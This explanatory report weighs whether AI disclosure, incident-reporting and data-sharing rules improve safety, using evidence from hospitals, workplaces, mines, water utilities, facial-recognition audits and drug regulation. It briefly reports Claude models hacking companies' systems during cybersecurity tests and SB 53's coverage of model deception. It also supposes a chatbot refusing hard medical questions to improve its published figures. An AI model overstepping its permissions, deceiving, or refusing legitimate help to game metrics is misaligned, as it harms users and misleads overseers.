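# Whether disclosure and data-sharing requirements make deployed AI systems safer

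## What are AI developers asked to disclose, and to whom?

Disclosure requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) legally oblige developers to tell the public or an authority something about an AI system, its testing or its failures. Data-sharing requirements go further by giving outsiders access to records of how people use a system, either raw or in summary. Both kinds of requirement are recent. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a Washington think tank. These laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act contains similar duties.

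Companies already publish some of this voluntarily, though lately less of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) gave major developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the previous year's index. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their main models after release.

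### The model and the product around it

An AI model is a trained program that takes in text, images or sound and produces a response. Few people use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software for processing content. A deployed system is the model together with the product around it, as people use it.

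A question typed into a chatbot can pass through several of these parts. The company's software precedes it with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. A routing program may choose which of several models will answer. A filter checks the question, the model writes a reply, perhaps after searching the web, and a filter checks the reply before it reaches the screen. The company can change any of the other parts without changing the model, and the answer may change as a result.

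The product built around a model can affect how well it performs on tests. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the ordinary chat page and the API, the connection that programmers use to send requests directly to a model and that researchers often use to run tests. Across nine standard tests, with five runs of each question, the API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate and 2.1 points more consistent from one run to the next. For ChatGPT, the gap between the chat page and the API was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

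The team then tried to recreate the chat page through the API by adding system prompts that had circulated online and varying the settings, but this did not reliably close the gap. The average gap of 3.4 points is modest, and some of it may come from comparing slightly different models. The companies do not generally reveal exactly which version the chat page uses, so an outside tester cannot tell.

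The product also changes after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and that the company has not publicly disclosed. It can be further training of the model, an edit to the system prompt, a looser filter or a new routing rule. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on what they publish about such changes. Seven published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that those results describe the system now answering requests. For instance, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 reports test scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not link each score to one of the dated versions that programmers connect to.

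A single rater did this scoring, and a co-author later audited the evidence. The scoring used public material, so the companies may well keep better records internally. Linking a test to the deployed version is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version of a model with a code computed from its contents. Anyone who noted the code during a test can later check that the same version is running.

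Even a documented change to a model is easy to miss if the model's name stays the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases.

### What, to whom and when

Some disclosures describe how a system should behave and where the developer knows it fails. Official system prompts for Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are public, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey of users' views on such prompts, took its examples from them. A system prompt shows what the company instructed the model to do, but readers need test results to learn whether the model complies.

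Developers usually publish descriptions and test results together in a system card, a document released with a model that sets out its tests, limits and safeguards. The system card grew out of the model card, a standard record for a single model that dates from 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the broader system card, on the argument that risk arises in the finished product as well as in the model. System cards have grown long, and Abraham and Bucknall put the one for Claude Opus 4.7 at more than two hundred pages. Claude's developer, Anthropic (2026), also publishes summary tables on its website. The table for Claude Sonnet 5.5 covers the model's capabilities, acceptable uses and release date.

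An incident report notifies an authority that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) prefers the term adverse event reporting and points to precedents in medicine and transport. Laws differ on whether the harm must have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act counts mainly harm that has already happened, while California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also covers some deception by a model that only raises the risk of catastrophe. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) cites, as an example, Anthropic's account of Claude models that hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

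The last kind of content is live interaction data, meaning records of real users' exchanges with a deployed system and figures computed from them. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, groups conversations by similarity, and Claude then labels each group. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), the purpose is to find uses that nobody had thought to look for. A list of known failures would not reveal such uses. Usage figures alone do not show whether anyone was harmed, so *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats usage data and impact data as separate categories. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released very general, anonymised usage statistics.

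Who receives the information depends partly on how much harm its misuse could cause. Developers publish system cards for anyone to read. Under SB 53, they report the most serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Deciding who should see raw conversations is harder, because people tell chatbots private things. Sharing them only with approved researchers is the obvious compromise. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent in social media by requiring the largest online platforms to give researchers vetted by a regulator access to certain data.

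*Information Flow*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), distinguishes information that companies provide from information that outsiders obtain through access to a system. Access lets outsiders, rather than the company, decide which questions to answer, within the limits set by privacy, security and trade secrets.

The timing of disclosure also varies. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. Developers can only report usage statistics after release. The EU's duty to report serious incidents starts once harm has occurred. Much can go unreported between release and harm. Merken and Scarcella note that a US company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to make it public if no data breach, investor loss or consumer injury follows and no industry-specific rule applies.

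Abraham and Bucknall propose tying a company's duties to changes in its product. If what the system can do or refuses to do shifted substantially, the company would have to test it again. If its answers to a fixed set of prompts drifted measurably, the company would have to update the documents. If the company edited a component such as the system prompt or a filter, it would have to log a notice within a set period. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and concede that companies could tune a product to the reference tests while its other behavior drifted.

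None of this requires anyone to understand a model's internal computation. NTIA distinguishes transparency (what a system did) from explainability (how it reached a decision) and interpretability (how people can make sense of its output). A company could report every incident promptly without knowing why the model behaved as it did, and a complete account of the model's inner workings would not show how many users it had misled. OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of an international set of AI principles, adds that transparency does not generally require sharing source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome.

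### From disclosure to less harm

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose for a common medicine, and a law requires its developer to disclose known failures. What has to happen before fewer people take the wrong dose?

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, asked a similar question about disclosure rules in other fields, among them food labels, car safety ratings and pollution reports. The policies that worked followed what they call an action cycle. People notice and understand new information and change their choices because of it; the company then notices the changed choices and responds in a way that reduces the risk. For AI it helps to start the cycle earlier, with what the developer knows, and to allow for readers other than customers. That gives five steps:

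1. The developer has the information.
2. The developer reports it truthfully.
3. Someone can understand the report.
4. That person has the power and the motive to act.
5. The action works.

The policy works only if all five steps hold. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is invented, and real steps are hardly independent, since a company that expects a competent reader has more reason to be truthful. Still, a policy can usually fail even when each of its steps is likely to hold.

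Developers don't automatically have the information they are asked to disclose. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug on an AI system's advice goes to a hospital, and the hospital has no particular reason to call the developer. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which the company can monitor directly. Harm that happens at home or at work is probably harder to detect, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that for some diffuse harms the only source of information is a report from the people affected.

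Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) observe in *Transparency Policies* that organisations have many reasons to minimise or distort what they must disclose, and they consider substantial penalties essential to a successful disclosure system. Enforcing those penalties requires checking what companies report. When they wrote, no authority systematically audited the figures that US companies filed on toxic pollution, so nobody knew how accurate those figures were.

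There is some direct evidence from AI for the third step. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. In the survey, 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group agreed that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 28% of the users. The team recruited through an online panel and personal contacts, so the percentages do not represent all users, builders or policy workers, and they measure satisfaction rather than comprehension. Still, the higher satisfaction among builders and lower satisfaction among users are consistent with technical people writing these documents largely for one another. This matters less if a specialist reads the documents on the public's behalf. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos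 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, attempts this by comparing how far an outsider could verify system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

A reader who understands a disclosure may still be unable to act on it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) lists what makes information actionable, including a legal way to force the organisation to change, damage to its reputation, and the freedom to leave for another service. A patient can switch chatbots, but an employee often has to use the one their firm bought. Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance* summarises a review by Archon Fung and Stephen Kosack, who judged eleven of sixteen transparency initiatives successful. Initiatives succeeded more often where people had competing options or officials were willing to act. The sample is small, and these projects aimed at better governance,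 not safer products, but the pattern is what we would expect from the fourth step.

Disclosure requirements can also prompt people inside the company to act. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes interviews with mutual fund professionals, which suggest that drafting accurate disclosures changes how funds design and manage their products, whether or not small investors read the disclosures.

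Finally, the action has to work. A developer may add a warning about doses that users then ignore, or it may fix the failure it had to report and neglect another that it didn't have to report. Weil and colleagues describe the second problem in hospitals. Those required by law to disclose some aspects of patient safety could respond in ways that increased unreported risks, or could become less willing to admit the sickest patients. Even a disclosure that works protects people unevenly, because some people act on it and others never hear of it. Fung and colleagues give leaded petrol as a case where uneven protection was unacceptable. Congress banned the fuel instead of requiring a label with its lead content and letting drivers choose.

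The main alternative to disclosure for AI is approval before sale. An authority examines the developer's evidence that a product is acceptably safe, and the developer cannot put it on the market until the authority is satisfied. Users then do not have to discover the failures themselves.

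## How could publishing information make a product safer?

Developers know more about their AI systems than customers or regulators do, and the case for disclosure starts there. A developer holds the training records, internal test results and usage logs. Customers see only the answers they get, and a regulator sees little more than the developer chooses to publish. If buyers cannot tell a carefully built product from a careless one, a company earns nothing from being careful, and economists would expect companies to take too little care.

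Lawmakers have the same problem when they write rules. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that AI policy should be based on evidence and should also help produce evidence faster. Among other measures, they propose that AI companies disclose more about their safety practices.

Calls for evidence can also serve as a reason to wait. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and colleagues warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by asking for more evidence. If AI companies hold most of the data, lawmakers who need data before they can require its disclosure will never be able to require it. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules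 to produce evidence, and they list fifteen goals for such rules.

This is a good argument for disclosure as a way of finding things out. Whether disclosure also makes products safer is a separate question.

Some developers ask for disclosure rules. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) presents them as an interim step, since agreed safety standards and test methods could take months or years to develop. The proposal covers only the largest developers, with suggested thresholds of roughly $100 million in annual revenue or roughly $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which also exempts smaller companies. Anthropic already published system cards, so rules like these would require little extra work from it and would bind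 competitors that published less. The proposal may still be a good one, but a developer's support for it is weak evidence that it would work. According to Developments Today's *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement*, the company now also wants outside audits before the release of some models.

Disclosure could make a product safer in at least five ways. Buyers could switch to safer products. Companies could improve their products to protect their reputations. Regulators and courts could use the information as evidence. Companies could learn from one another's failures. And preparing the report could lead a company to find its own problems, or finally deal with them. Economists have measured how safety changed after disclosure began in heart surgery, ordinary workplaces, mines and water supply. Their results support some of these mechanisms much better than others.

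### Buyers choose differently

In December 1990 New York began publishing report cards that gave each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992 with figures for hospitals and individual surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to test whether treatment and health changed more in these two states after the report cards appeared than in the rest of the country over the same years. This method is known as difference-in-differences, and the records covered 1987 to 1994.

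Sicker heart attack patients went more often to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases. This is roughly what supporters of report cards would hope for.

Surgeons could also choose their patients, though. A surgeon knows more about a patient than the state's statisticians do, and can improve a published death rate by turning away people who are likely to die. Dranove and colleagues used patients' hospital costs in the previous year to measure how ill they were. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5% healthier relative to bypass patients elsewhere, while heart attack patients in general did not. In an earlier survey that the team cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

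To measure the effect on health, the team followed nearly 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Among those who had been in hospital the year before, the report cards raised readmissions for heart failure by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Deaths in this group rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, and did not change measurably under the other. Healthier patients had more operations but gained little from them.

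Dranove and colleagues got a different result when they looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as the published figures did. Among those patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had attributed a similar fall in New York to better care, but Dranove and colleagues thought the patients having surgery were healthier.

Their data covers at most the first four years of the report cards, and hospitals may improve more slowly than they learn to select patients. Only two states published report cards, so some other change in those states could also have contributed to the results. The team still found harm to sicker patients when it used only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison.

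A chatbot company could do much the same thing if the law made it publish its rate of harmful medical answers. The easiest way to lower the rate might be to refuse the harder medical questions. The company's figures would improve, but the people asking those questions would go without help or ask a worse system.

### Companies protect their reputations

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects fewer than 1% of the workplaces it oversees each year. In 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others). Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, except that the second is more likely to appear in the local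 newspaper. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, works well here because OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it.

Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. After allowing for this, Johnson estimates that one press release led to 1.68 fewer violations per inspection at these workplaces, a 73% fall from the average of 2.3. The estimate is imprecise, and the data would also fit a true effect of around 0.4 violations, less than a fifth of the average. The effect shrinks with distance, to 0.66 violations when all workplaces in the sector within fifty kilometres are included.

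In the published paper, Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, so it depends a good deal on how it is calculated. In the draft, Johnson also found that in the three years after a penalty above the cutoff, neighbouring workplaces had 47% fewer of the inspections that OSHA opens after a death or several serious injuries.

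There is less evidence about the workplaces that OSHA named. They had fewer violations afterwards, but Johnson could follow only a few hundred of their inspections. When he left out inspections prompted by a complaint, a referral or an accident, the drop was no longer distinguishable from chance.

Johnson argues that employers were worried about their workers' opinion. A press release led to 1.77 fewer violations at workplaces within ten kilometres where unions were relatively strong, but made no difference where they were weak. The same split appears between states with and without right-to-work laws, which stop unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees. Business customers' opinions can matter too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

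Chatbot users have no organization like a union to bargain with developers on their behalf. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system for thousands of staff is better able to press the developer to make it safer, if it reads the disclosures and can switch to another supplier.

Where information is published may affect safety, and mining provides a test. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that Congress passed in 2010, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports, even though those records were already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, measured the effect of this change by comparing the mines of SEC-registered owners with other mines. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure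 as Tool for Social Change*, reports the working paper's estimates of about 11% fewer safety citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries, with some loss of productivity.

Pressure from investors is the obvious explanation. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the research, reports that a company's shares fell 0.39% on average when it disclosed an order from inspectors about an imminent danger. Managers may also have paid more attention to their safety record once they had to present it to shareholders.

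The comparison is weaker than Johnson's, because registered companies differ from other mine owners in many ways. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which belonged to a listed company, killed 29 miners three months before the Act passed. The disaster could have pushed listed companies in particular to improve even without the new rule.

### Regulators and courts gain evidence

When a company publishes a safety claim, a regulator can compare it with what the company did. A company that has reported a fault will also struggle to deny later in court that it knew about it. This mechanism seems sound, and it may turn out to be the most important one for AI, since the authorities have so little information of their own.

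The evidence from workplaces and mines does not test whether disclosure improves safety by giving regulators new information. OSHA's press releases described violations that its own inspectors had found, and mining companies repeated citations that the government had issued, so the regulators learned nothing new. AI developers would instead have to inform an authority that has few inspectors and few binding standards.

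That difference also limits how far the good results apply to system cards. A developer decides which tests go into its system card, how to run them and how to describe the results, whereas an employer could not choose what the inspector wrote down. An honest system card may be very useful, but we should expect it to be more favorable to the company than an inspection report.

Legal exposure can also discourage a company from looking for problems in its product. If every internal finding may end up in a lawsuit, lawyers will advise staff to write less down, or to test less. A disclosure requirement that covers only known problems also gives a developer a reason not to look for them.

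### Companies learn from one another's failures

Sharing information about weaknesses should work well for AI, because developers build similar models by similar methods, and a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's. If the first company to find a weakness had to tell the others, they could fix it before anyone used it against them.

In Johnson's data, violations of the rules mentioned in an OSHA press release fell by 0.22 per inspection, and violations of all other rules fell by the same amount. This is a rough test of whether employers read the releases to learn which rules inspectors were enforcing. If they did, they would fix the violations described in the release and leave others alone. Johnson took a similar pattern in his draft as evidence against this kind of learning.

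Learning could explain more of the drop than this suggests. The violations mentioned in the press release were rarer to begin with, so the same absolute drop amounts to about 25% of them and only 15% of the others, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Learning what an inspector is checking for is also different from learning how another company's system failed. Engineers need technical detail to learn from another company's failure, and press releases rarely contain it because companies have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves.

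### Companies deal with their own problems

In 1996 Congress required US water utilities to prepare a yearly report for customers on the quality of their water, including any violations of the legal limits. The smallest utilities only had to supply it on request. Those with more than 500 customers had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 had to mail it to every household.

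Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003 in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008). The requirement to mail their reports led larger utilities to cut total violations by 30 to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57%.

Bennear and Olmstead later repeated the exercise for the whole country with Baker, in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2023), using records of 46,900 water systems from 1990 to 2001. They matched utilities that had to publish reports with similar ones that did not, and compared the changes in each group after the reports began. Having to publish reduced health violations by about 33%, or 0.04 violations per utility per year. The effect held steady through 2001. Fung and colleagues had expected it to fade, because utilities gained little from disclosing and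 no citizen groups were taking up the issue.

By elimination, Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation for this is that utilities improved their own processes. Customers can hardly have caused the change by going elsewhere, because nearly every utility is a local monopoly, and drinking water is such a tiny part of what it sells that a household switching to bottled water would barely affect its income. Political pressure from angry customers is more plausible, but one might then expect a bigger response in richer or better educated places, and the researchers found no consistent sign of one.

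Utilities had been reporting violations to the federal government for years, so they can't have discovered them through the new reports. It seems more likely that having to tell customers about the violations made managers take them seriously. Baker and colleagues have no data on what happened inside the utilities, and their figures on customers are for whole counties, so this remains a reasonable guess.

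The results have some weaknesses. The Massachusetts effect came from utilities that had to mail their reports, but in the national data, mailing made no consistent difference beyond publishing. When Baker and colleagues excluded utilities with more than 10,000 customers and controlled more flexibly for size, the main effect disappeared, so larger utilities may account for most of it. Utilities also take their own water samples, and Bennear and colleagues had earlier found some of them sampling in ways that avoided detecting violations. Part of the reported improvement may therefore not reflect safer water.

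For AI developers, this is probably the most encouraging of the five mechanisms, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the disclosures closely. But it does require something definite to report. The utilities had legal limits for each contaminant, and a year with a violation looked worse than a year without one. A developer that writes a general description of its approach to safety doesn't have to report anything comparably embarrassing.

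### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think most of these policies are useless. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they call mandated disclosure perhaps the most common and least successful form of regulation in American law. Their examples include mortgage papers, medical consent forms and the online terms and conditions that people accept without reading.

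They argue that disclosure laws, which are meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar and complicated decisions well, work only if every step succeeds, from the law-maker's choice of information to the reader's use of it. In their view, most people don't want to study a subject such as mortgages to make one decision, and many find the numbers hard to follow. Each new disclosure also competes with all the others for the same few minutes of attention, so a requirement that looks sensible by itself adds to the disclosures that nobody reads. Simpler forms help only a little, because the decision itself is complicated.

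Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because the rules cost the government almost nothing and offend hardly anyone. A disclosure rule does harm when it takes the place of one that would have protected people directly.

Fung, Graham and Weil had answered much of this before the book appeared. They agree that many disclosure policies fail, but they blame the design. Their action cycle starts only when information reaches people as they are deciding, in a form that fits their habits, as a hygiene grade in a restaurant window does. On this view, a long technical document was always unlikely to work, and we can infer little from its failure about whether a well-placed grade would.

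The outcome studies suggest that both sides overestimate the ordinary reader's role. Safety improved among employers who worried about their workers, mine owners who answered to investors, and water utilities whose customers had nowhere else to go. In heart surgery, where the public was supposed to choose, the sickest patients fared worse. Ben-Shahar and Schneider therefore have a strong case against expecting chatbot users to protect themselves by reading a two-hundred-page system card, but a much weaker one against a report that goes to a regulator, a large customer or an insurer, or that mainly affects the people who have to write it.

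The positive results also call for caution, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a policy had a measurable effect than studies that find none, and economists study the policies that have good data. Ben-Shahar and Schneider drew on a much wider range of disclosures, most of which nobody has evaluated by counting injuries.

### The Gender Shades audit

The closest AI equivalent to these studies dates from 2018 and concerns a much simpler technology than today's chatbots. In a project called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed from a photograph whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs' error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini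 and Gebru named the suppliers, which were IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) followed up on the first audit in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, to about 17% at IBM, 4% at Face++ and below 2% at Microsoft. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%.

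Comparing the named companies with Amazon and Kairos can't establish that public naming caused the difference. The first round of testing didn't include those two companies' programs, so we don't know whether, or by how much, they had improved over the same period. There were only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. Some of them may have been about to release a better version anyway. IBM's new error rate was also not far below that of Kairos, which had faced no publicity. Still, all three named companies made their largest gains on the group that the audit had drawn attention to, which would be an odd coincidence if the audit had played no part.

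The improvement may also have been limited mainly to photographs like those in the test, since the companies knew what kind it used and could work on those. Greater accuracy also did not settle whether anyone should use such programs. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender classification from its service.

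Gender Shades was much more like an OSHA press release than a system card, because outside researchers chose the test, ran it and published the companies' names. No law required these companies to disclose anything.

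## What do drug trials settle, and what is learned after approval?

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to show that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, using trials that it normally runs and pays for itself. If the evidence is unclear, the medicine stays off the market. Companies can sell most other products, such as ladders, without prior approval, and whoever thinks a product is dangerous has to make the case.

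### From honest labels to proof before sale

The US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but it didn't require companies to test a drug before selling it.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

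Massengill had a commercial reason not to poison its customers, but it still didn't run the tests. The labelling law nearly failed too, because FDA inspectors could seize the stock only on the grounds that the word "elixir" implied the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. Inspectors and local officials recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons, and the deaths came from what they didn't recover.

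Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. Companies now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But they did not need the agency's explicit consent. They could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, at first 60 days.

Thalidomide showed how much could depend on one official under this system. Companies in Europe sold it as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness. According to Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States, Part II* (2024), Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the American application, blocked the drug by repeatedly asking for better safety data. While she waited, doctors abroad linked it to babies born with malformed limbs. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* counts more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide.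 About 20,000 Americans still took thalidomide in a loosely run trial before anyone stopped it. Seventeen American births of deformed infants had a known link to the drug.

In 1962 Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies had to prove effectiveness as well as safety, using well-controlled clinical studies, and had to report serious side effects after approval. The FDA now had to approve each drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could sell a drug if the FDA didn't object.

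Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness alone would not have stopped it. Requiring proof of effectiveness still protects people, because even a small risk is not worth taking for a drug that does nothing. The FDA found many such drugs when it had outside experts re-examine the medicines that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962 on safety evidence alone. By 1984, it had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective.

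Some economists think the 1962 law did more harm than good. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving their quality. Others replied that the decline began before 1962. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a drug that arrived late or never.

### The three phases

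A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, and needs the FDA's permission before giving it to people. In phase 1, about 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 trials usually have 300 to 3,000 patients. Researchers randomly assign some to get the drug and the others to get a placebo or an existing treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a large difference in their outcomes is probably due to the drug.

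The FDA has generally wanted at least two convincing trials. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift over the past decade towards faster approvals, with more evidence gathered afterwards. In 2024, more than two-thirds of new drugs won approval based on a single study, according to Stanford research cited in KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026).

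### What a clean trial can miss

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction *p* of the people who take it. Each patient has a 1 − *p* chance of avoiding it, so the chance that all *n* patients in a trial avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the largest *p* that would make a trial with no cases unsurprising is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

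| Patients in the trial, none harmed | Highest rate the trial leaves open | People harmed among ten million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may well be zero. But the trial cannot tell us which.

Many trials are too small to reach even the third row. Most trials that support FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. For a drug intended for long-term use in a condition that isn't life-threatening, international guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people should take it before approval, but only about 100 of them need to take it for a year. If none of those 100 suffers a particular harm, it could still affect 3% of people who take the drug for that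 long. A year is also too short to detect a harm that takes five years to develop.

The rule of three also assumes that researchers would recognise a case caused by the drug. That is reasonable for liver failure in a healthy young adult, but not for a heart attack in a 70-year-old. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack within a year anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among ten million users, the drug would cause 50,000 extra heart attacks a year, and none would look unusual to the doctor treating it.

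Trial patients also differ from the people who take a drug after approval. Researchers usually exclude pregnant women, and often exclude people who have several illnesses or take many other medicines.

### Reports from doctors and patients

Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients can voluntarily report suspected side effects to the FDA or the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the reports it receives on to the FDA, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and missing from the label. A report shows only that someone suspected the drug caused the problem. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) suggests the FDA's incident reporting as a possible model for AI.

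Analysts look for drugs that appear with a particular reaction more often than expected. If the database holds 400 reports about a new drug and 20 of them (5%) mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is 5. British researchers proposed in 2001 that a ratio of at least 2 should count as a signal if there were at least three reports and a statistical test suggested that the excess was not just chance. The FDA uses a related method that pulls ratios based on very few reports towards 1, because a single report of a very rare reaction could otherwise produce an enormous ratio.

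A signal is a reason to investigate, but it can't be used to calculate the risk of taking the drug, because the database doesn't record how many people took it. Twenty reports could come from among 2,000 users or 2 million.

Most side effects also go unreported. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions reported to authorities with those found by closer monitoring. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Doctors were not reliably better at reporting serious ones. For serious reactions, under-reporting fell to 80% in some of the general practice studies but stayed at about 95% in the hospital studies that measured it.

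The studies varied too much to correct for underreporting by multiplying every count by about 17. The reporting ratio is less sensitive to underreporting than the raw count. If doctors reported 6% of every kind of reaction to every drug, the ratio would be the same as with full reporting. But they don't report evenly. They pay more attention to new drugs, and a news story or a lawsuit can bring in hundreds of reports about one side effect. A heart attack in an elderly patient may never prompt a report, because the doctor has no reason to suspect the medicine.

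### Vioxx

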